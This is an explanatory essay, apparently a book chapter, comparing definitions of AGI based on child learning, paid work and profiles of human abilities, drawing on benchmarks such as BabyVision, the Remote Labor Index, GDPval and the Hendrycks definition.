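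With so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its design, as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) observes. A poor score therefore shows that one design can't extract the grammar from 100 million words, but a better design might. The score is also weak evidence about the wider ability that matters for AGI. Frank's stronger example is a child who has heard very little language but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023 he wrote that models with human-sized training sets couldn't do anything like this. BLiMP doesn't test for this ability. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in this year's challenge, but that won't test for it either if it stays with grammar.

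### What a camera on a child's head recorded

Text leaves out what children see while they listen. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one Australian boy wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and came with some 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their neural network started with no knowledge of words or objects. It learned to match each video frame with what someone was saying at the time and to distinguish these pairs from mismatched ones.

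The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the boy's surroundings. Over 22 words it chose correctly 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned from 400 million captioned images, got 67%. So a network with no core knowledge built in can learn what some words refer to from a small sample of one child's experience. It did much worse with pictures of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds, getting only 35% across 64 kinds of object, whereas two-year-olds can usually recognize a new cup as a cup.

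More video has helped only somewhat. The BabyView project, which Bria Long and colleagues described later in 2024, collected nearly 500 hours of video from young children. Models improved with more of this video. But although children learn well from such unselected experience, the models still did worse than those trained on pictures and text selected for the purpose, particularly on visual tasks.

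### Tests that children have taken

Another way to compare models with children is to give both the same problems, regardless of how the model learned. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that need little language, such as which line leads to which bin, how many blocks are in a pile, and which piece fits a gap. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. Counting blocks was among the hardest tasks for the models. No model got more than 20.5% of those questions right, while the adults got all of them right.

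Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each age group, took a shorter, 20-question version of the test. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better, but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The exact ages don't mean much, because the children all came from one school population and each question is worth five points. Chen and colleagues think the models failed because they turned shapes into words. For instance, when one model traced a line through a tangle, it described the route in steps and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

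These scores went out of date within months. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its model Kimi K3 on a page that lists scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for K3 (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot had some interest in the outcome, and several of its staff had worked on BabyVision, but it ranked its own model below both competitors.

The models in July could also run Python programs, which the earlier models and the adults could not. A program can enlarge part of a picture or measure it exactly. On ZeroBench, another visual test in Moonshot's table, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain on BabyVision came from better sight and how much from the tool. As whole systems, including the harness, the best ones now come close to adults on BabyVision.

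Despite its name, BabyVision tests what a model can already do compared with children, not how it learns. A model could reach 90% after far more practice than any child would sit through. The BabyVision team made 1,400 extra examples to see how much training would help.

### Evolution as the child's pretraining

All these comparisons start at birth, and many people think this is a mistake because evolution had been shaping animal brains for hundreds of millions of years before then. On this view, a language model's training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so the fair comparison is between a child learning a game and a trained model learning the same game from its context. Core knowledge supports this objection to the extent that it is innate.

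The usual reply is that the genome is too small. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 775 million bytes, and it has to specify the liver as well as the brain. LeCun's training set was over 25,000 times as large. A finished model's weights wouldn't fit in the genome either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at the four bits each that Kimi describes would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, about 1,800 times the size of the genome. Evolution can't have given the child anything like a stored copy of what a model has learned.

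But the reply is weaker than it seems, because a genome can be useful without storing facts. It can specify a good way to learn and a rough plan for wiring the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that fitting the plan into such a small genome may even have favoured general rules over details. The genome would also have room for some specific knowledge, and an innate grammar would add very little. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of a language comes to about 1.5 million bytes, nearly all of it about words, with grammar taking up well under a thousand bits.

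For defining AGI, it matters what evolution gave children. If it gave them much of the knowledge they need, then in Chollet's terms they have strong priors, and their speed is less impressive. If it gave them a better way to learn almost anything, they are more intelligent learners than present machines, however long that ability took to evolve. The best evidence for a better way to learn comes from recent inventions. People didn't evolve to read, drive or write software, yet a teenager can learn to drive in some tens of hours. Sutskever makes much the same argument about mathematics and programming. This evidence isn't conclusive, since driving relies on eyesight and a sense of space that evolution had a long time to refine, but it is hard to see how inherited skills such as catching prey could explain people's ability to learn algebra.

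The objection also applies to machines. Turing compared the design of his child machine to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he expected the experimenter to work faster than natural selection. Current models use training methods that took decades of research to develop, but a model's word count doesn't include that research.

### A standard, a method or a proof of possibility

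A child makes a poor standard for AGI. A model trained on trillions of words would meet ARC Prize's definition if it could learn any new job in the time a person takes, so requiring it to learn from as little data as a child does would be too strict. A standard based on what a child can do would be too lenient, because a five-year-old can't hold any job, and a machine at that level wouldn't satisfy anyone who defines AGI by useful work. That is presumably why Sutskever describes a 15-year-old who is ready to start a job.

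As a method, the comparison has produced little so far. Copying the child's vocabulary and conversations has had no consistent effect in BabyLM, and the competition's best results have come from changes to the training procedure, such as having a model predict hidden words as well as the next one. The large models that now do well on BabyVision were trained in a way that doesn't resemble how a child learns. Someone may still find out what children do differently and build it into a machine, but so far we can't describe it well enough to copy.

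The comparison is much better as proof of what is possible. A child is a physical system that learns to speak, and to play a new board game, after hearing somewhere between 6 and 60 million words. The child also has a body, a genome and patient adults to help, and we don't know how much of the speed comes from each. But the child does show that no law of nature requires a trillion words for this kind of learning. This matters most to people who want machines to learn where data is scarce, such as in a rare disease or a trade with few written records, because developers can't make up for slow learning there by adding more text.

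## Defining AGI by the work a system can do

Under definitions based on work, a machine is an AGI if it can do the jobs that people do for pay, whether it learned them from a trillion words or from a few months working beside a supervisor. Chollet's formula and the comparison with children, by contrast, both concern how a system learned its skills.

Defining AGI by work is attractive because we already know how to judge work. A client can check that a repaired engine starts without having a theory of intelligence or looking inside the machine that repaired it. Many people also have work in mind when they worry about AGI. A paralegal learns more about her future from hearing that a program can do her job than from hearing that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Brynjolfsson (2022) is concerned with power as well as wages, and warns of a "Turing Trap" in which people who have lost their economic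 and political power cannot improve their position.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's typed conversation. To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the main passage. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, and used them again in a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). The 22 jobs in his sample range from financial examiner and geographer to dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them, and his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

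If machines could do 300 of 1,500 jobs acceptably, they would score 20%. Each job counts once, so geographer counts as much as retail salesperson, although far fewer people are geographers. Deciding what "acceptably" means is harder than calculating the score. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all.

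Exams have another weakness. In a contribution to an OECD volume, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that exam designers take for granted that candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who watches someone drive a lorry for an hour can assume that the driver also knows a child may follow a ball into the road. That inference fails for a machine, as in Chollet's example of chess.

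People who do the job may be better judges. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took over 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and gathered more than 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs. They found little evidence that AI's abilities surge on small groups of tasks. Their method comes close to what Nilsson had in mind, but it scores tasks separately, and a machine that can do most of a job's tasks can't necessarily do the job.

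### OpenAI's charter and Amodei's "powerful AI"

The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but most of these terms are open to interpretation.

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition rules out tools that depend on a person to run them. A spreadsheet adds faster than any bookkeeper, but a person has to choose what to enter and notice that an invoice is missing. OpenAI doesn't explain how much human help a system can get and still count as highly autonomous. If a machine does ten hours' worth of work and a person then spends an hour correcting it, the employer has saved a lot of money, but the machine hasn't done the job by itself.

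"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably". Taken literally, it excludes a machine that does every job exactly as well as people do, even if it costs a hundredth as much.

"Most" needs a unit, which could be jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose every occupation consists of 20 tasks, and a machine outperforms people at 18 of them but can't do the other two. It then outperforms people at 90% of all tasks but couldn't completely replace a worker in any occupation.

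"Economically valuable" work presumably means work that someone pays for. That excludes looking after one's own children but includes nursing and roofing, so a literal reading covers a great deal of physical work. OpenAI hasn't always used this definition. A 2024 copy of its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

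Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and too associated with science fiction. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its operators could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

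Amodei compares the machine with the best specialists, while OpenAI's charter compares it with humans in general. A system that outperformed ordinary workers in most jobs but never had an original scientific idea could satisfy the charter without being "powerful AI" in Amodei's sense. A system could also be a brilliant scientist but fail to meet the charter's definition, because it might not outperform people at most paid work until someone built robots that let it do physical tasks. Amodei's definition is more useful for thinking about how fast science might advance, partly because it specifies speed and the number of copies, while the charter's is more relevant to who will still have a job.

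### A definition with money attached

For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. According to company rules quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim.

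The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year contained a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

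The threshold makes sense as a contract term because it protected the early investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them what it had promised. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because profit also depends on the market. A company can make $100 billion from an excellent search engine, while a machine that could do every job on Nilsson's list might earn its owner little if three competitors sold equally good ones.

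The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but again didn't publish the definition.

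The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems right, since the payments and the licence now have fixed end dates.

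Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition false. In the contract, for example, two sophisticated companies with good reason to be precise first replaced "most economically valuable work" with a sum of money, then handed the decision to a panel, and finally chose calendar dates.

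### Tests made of paid work

Researchers can measure work more directly by giving machines jobs that someone has already paid a person to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed to complete it, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

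In this test, an AI system receives a project's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of projects, or six, to that standard. Scale Labs, part of the company that built the test with the Center for AI Safety, found that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

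Newer systems do considerably better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gain took less than eight months, though some of it may come from the center's improvements to the software around the models. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

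AI models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's version with an expert's without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert a little under half the time. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

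In the autumn of 2025, the best systems were close to professionals on one test of paid work and nearly useless on another. The kind of work partly explains the gap. Mazeika and colleagues note that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while much freelance work involves design, audio or video. Project length probably matters too. If a system gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole project without a mistake only about 35% of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and it doesn't correct them.

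The Remote Labor Index also shows that whether a system can do "most" work can depend on whether work is counted in projects or dollars. Half of its projects cost $200 or less. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have automated 50% of the projects but earned at most about a sixth of their $144,000 total cost.

Neither test covers a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions, but a large part of many jobs is working out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness in practice, but conclude that even high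 scores wouldn't imply that AI could automate digital professions from end to end.

The newest figures are for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind September's claims that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. According to Zapier's announcement, reproduced in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.8% and no model had previously passed 40%. This is rapid progress, but neither figure estimates the share of paid work that Astra can do. The 59.3% score would count as "most" work only if the tasks in Agents' Last Exam were a fair sample of the economy.

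### Jobs that change and machines that nobody uses

A list of jobs goes out of date, partly because automation changes what the jobs involve. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32% as the job became more specialised. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175% as the job became easier to enter. A machine that could do everything an accounting clerk once did might therefore not be able to do the job now.

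Falling prices make the problem worse, because once a machine can translate a contract for a few cents, translation makes up a smaller share of the economy's value. A system could therefore do more and more work while its share of "economically valuable work" stayed the same or fell.

A definition of AGI based on work can fix the list of tasks and their prices at a certain date. The Remote Labor Index does this by valuing each project at what the freelancer charged. The choice of date matters a great deal. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work, so a list from 1800 could wrongly count combine harvesters as AGI. Requiring autonomy would exclude a harvester with a driver, but not a fleet of harvesters that drove themselves. A recent list avoids this problem but needs regular replacement, and meeting it would show at most that a machine can do the work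 of, say, 2025.

Another difficulty is that a machine may be able to do a job that nobody uses it for. The law may require a licensed person to sign a document, or the machine may cost more than the worker. Tawil, in a Carnegie Endowment guide to the debate, describes a "patient" camp, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that expects AI to displace and complement labour over several decades or longer. As MIRI recounts, Nilsson addressed the difficulty by proposing to test whether we are able to automate jobs, regardless of whether anyone has done so, partly because many jobs of his time would probably disappear, as buggy-whip making had.

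Nilsson's answer is sensible, since a change in licensing law shouldn't make a machine more intelligent. But it makes the definition harder to check, because official statistics cover actual employment, while the ability to automate a job can be measured only with tests that leave out much of the job. Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't be used to decide whether a system is AGI without evidence that machines are replacing labour. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did, so comparing a system with human workers may not predict which jobs will disappear.

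Cost is easier to include than law. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper their whole set of projects becomes if the client always chooses the cheapest method that works. A machine that completes a $600 project for $10 saves $590, and one that fails saves nothing, however little it costs to run.

### Hands, and collections of narrow systems

People also include or exclude physical work as it suits them. Nilsson, in *The Future of Work*, wanted AI to automate all human tasks, "cognitive as well as physical", and at least eight of the 22 jobs in his sample are mainly manual. Amodei excludes a body but allows remote control of machines. A company whose models are good at office work has an obvious reason to leave out manual jobs. The remedy is to state the restriction openly. "AGI for remote work" is a good target and would still have enormous effects, but it shouldn't be presented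 as covering most of the economy.

The most important objection is that a collection of narrow systems might pass. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a literal reader could count 1,500 separate programs, each able to do one job, as AGI. MIRI calls such a combination a "Kludge AI" and says it would not have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that applying its technology to insurance would have required significant reprogramming. They compare this to brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task.

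In the abstract of his 2005 article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson also argues against special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He measured success by the work a system could do, but he expected systems to achieve it by learning.

Someone who cares only about effects can accept the collection as AGI, like the imaginary machine with every existing occupation built in. This is consistent, but the definition is then no longer about general intelligence, and it works only until a new occupation appears.

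In practice a collection would probably struggle long before that, because ordinary jobs keep changing. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* says AI has to "hold down a job", and an office worker who does that must cope with new software, a new manager and the occasional customer whose problem isn't in the manual. A year's trial in a real office would expose a machine that couldn't learn to handle such things. The Remote Labor Index can't test for this, because its creators made sure that each project's brief and files contained all the information needed to finish it.

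## Defining AGI by a profile of human abilities

Some researchers test abilities such as memory, reasoning and sight separately, and compare the machine with people on each one. They do this because a year's trial in a real office would show whether a machine can hold down a job, but it would be slow, and a failure might not reveal what the machine lacked. The separate tests produce a profile, like the report a psychologist writes after an intelligence test. Anyone who wants to define AGI this way has to decide how high the scores must be and whether a machine can still qualify with low scores on some abilities.

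Gaps in the profile matter because present systems are far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models also make mistakes in elementary mathematics, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Hassabis calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence" and thinks developers must fix it before they can reach AGI.

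### Six levels and two columns

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI systems into a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns show whether a system is narrow or general. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in an earlier version of the paper.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
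| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
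| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI.

With the grid, some arguments about AGI become arguments about which level to call AGI. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models already qualify corresponds to level 1. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits most other definitions, including Legg's, and that the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4.

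From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A machine's English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels stricter than they look. Many people write as well as the median fluent adult, but hardly anyone also matches the median trained person in contract law, organic chemistry and bookkeeping. If the list of tasks includes many specialised skills, no individual human would count as a Competent AGI.

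Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, but they include learning new skills in the general column of their grid. They call it a key prerequisite for generality, along with knowing when to ask a person for help. A prerequisite fits awkwardly with their rule that a system only has to do well on "most" tasks. A system that did well on 95 tasks out of 100 but failed the five that involved learning would pass on a literal count. They presumably wouldn't accept that result, since a system can't make up for a missing prerequisite elsewhere, but their grid allows it.

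Morris and colleagues also did not provide a test for placing systems on the grid. They describe their own placements as approximate and say that reliable ones would need a standard set of tasks.

### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a set of tasks and defined an AGI as an AI system at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, so "well-educated" here means more than having a degree.

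The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. Researchers built the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word lists well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

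Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
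| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
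| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as unable to handle images or sound. Most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing.

GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks require a system to recall the name of someone it met yesterday or the ending of a draft novel it read then, or to produce a balance sheet in a format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia, because a user has to explain everything again in each new conversation. Both models also earned none of the four retrieval points for not making up facts.

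The weights are harder to defend than the tasks. A card-sorting game, in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", is worth one point in 100, the same as skill at moving a mouse pointer. In Chollet's view, intelligence is almost entirely the ability to work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to emphasize breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

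The scores are also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, but two graders could reach different totals. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. GPT-5 earned nothing for visual reasoning, but the best models' scores on BabyVision later rose from about 50% to about 90% within months, with some help from Python programs.

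### Strengths that hide a missing ability

A system can sometimes use a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that can't store memories but can hold a lot of text in its context. If a developer puts a whole codebase or months of correspondence into the context, the model will seem to remember it. But rereading everything takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the method fails for jobs that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

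Search tools are another example. A model that misremembers facts can look them up, which makes its answers more accurate but doesn't improve its recall. Looking up documents also isn't the same as remembering experience. A new employee with access to every file still lacks what a colleague has learned from ten years of working with the same clients.

This argument is reasonable as a warning to people who forecast when AGI will arrive, but it is difficult to fit into a definition based on abilities. The address task only tests whether the system can recall an address. If its harness saved the address in a file in the morning and read it back in the afternoon, the user would get the right answer. People use diaries in the same way, and we don't usually fault them for it. Hendrycks and colleagues might reply that the file is a contortion, but then they are judging how the system remembers,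 not just whether it does.

A fair way to settle this is to use tasks that are harder to pass with saved notes. A note is enough for remembering an address, but it is less likely to be enough for a month of corrections to someone's writing style, which the system would have to apply to new documents without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues include a task of roughly this kind, which tests whether a system sticks to a user's preferences over time. If notes worked just as well on such tasks, it would be hard to explain what was still missing.

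### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0. If the weak score were 1 instead, the geometric mean would be about 63.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

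Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers to change the total. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that abilities depend on each other in ways an ordinary average ignores. He uses a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ from 0 to 1, and $p$ determines how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ penalize weak scores more, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ only the lowest score counts. Fourati's final measure is the average of $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1.

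GPT-5 scores 58% at $p = 1$, one point more than in the published table, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at −0.5 and −1. Its final score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The score at $p = 0$ is the geometric mean, which should be 0 because GPT-5 has a zero for one ability. But Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so the missing ability reduces the geometric mean by about three quarters rather than to 0.

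Fourati's measure rightly penalizes a zero, but it is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by one percentage point, but its score under Fourati's formula would have roughly doubled, to about 49%. Graders award these points by judgement, so one generous grader could have made GPT-5 look about twice as close to AGI.

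Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, and these scores are closer to the measure's 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and harder or easier puzzles would have produced different scores.

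Fourati also applies geometric means inside each domain. GPT-5's hearing score then falls from 60% to almost nothing, because the model got full marks for recognizing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. He takes this as a sign that even 24% is too generous, but the rule seems too strict, since plenty of people who can't keep a beat understand speech well. An adult deaf from birth could score close to zero in hearing, and a geometric mean across domains would then put her general intelligence close to zero too.

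An alternative is to set a minimum for each kind of ability. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. Its score in each family is its worst result on any of that family's groups of tests. Under this rule, strength in mathematics can't make up for poor memory. The thresholds can differ, so one could set a low threshold for musical judgement and a high one for reasoning.

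Applying the rule still requires deciding which abilities are essential. Hearing is clearly not essential, but memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A system that scores zero for memory storage may still count as AGI if the term means intelligence in the sense that such tests measure, but it probably doesn't if AGI has to do what an independent adult can do.

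### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 covers ten mental faculties and has no total score. They treat eight of the faculties as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several building blocks at once.

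Unlike the list from Hendrycks and colleagues, this one separates learning from memory, so failing to take in a new fact is a different fault from taking it in and later forgetting it. It also makes social cognition a separate faculty instead of spreading social skills across several domains. It leaves out speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues include. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed, but they note that it depends partly on hardware and the network.

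To build a profile, testers would give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same tools, to their sample of adults with a secondary education. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms. The tasks should stay private, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results.

If a test of historical knowledge lets an AI system search the internet, the test measures how well the system searches. Burnell and colleagues don't have a general solution and would decide case by case which tools to allow, but they insist that people taking the test should at least get the same tools.

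These percentiles mean something different from those in the Levels of AGI grid. Most school leavers have presumably forgotten any calculus they knew, so a system could beat the median adult at it with modest ability. Under the 2023 grid, the same system would be measured against people who can do calculus. A system above the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample in everything might therefore still fall short of Competent AGI.

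Burnell and colleagues think that lagging behind people in even one of the ten faculties would show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence. A human-level score in all ten is a demanding standard, because most adults in the sample would fail a test that required them to beat the median in every faculty. Half of them are below the median in any given faculty, so if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one in 11.

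Being "above the median in every faculty" is therefore a different requirement from being "as good as a typical person". Someone might still choose the median standard because they want an AGI to be better rounded than most people. But a lower threshold, such as the 20th percentile in every faculty, would come closer to the everyday idea of a person with no serious mental weakness.

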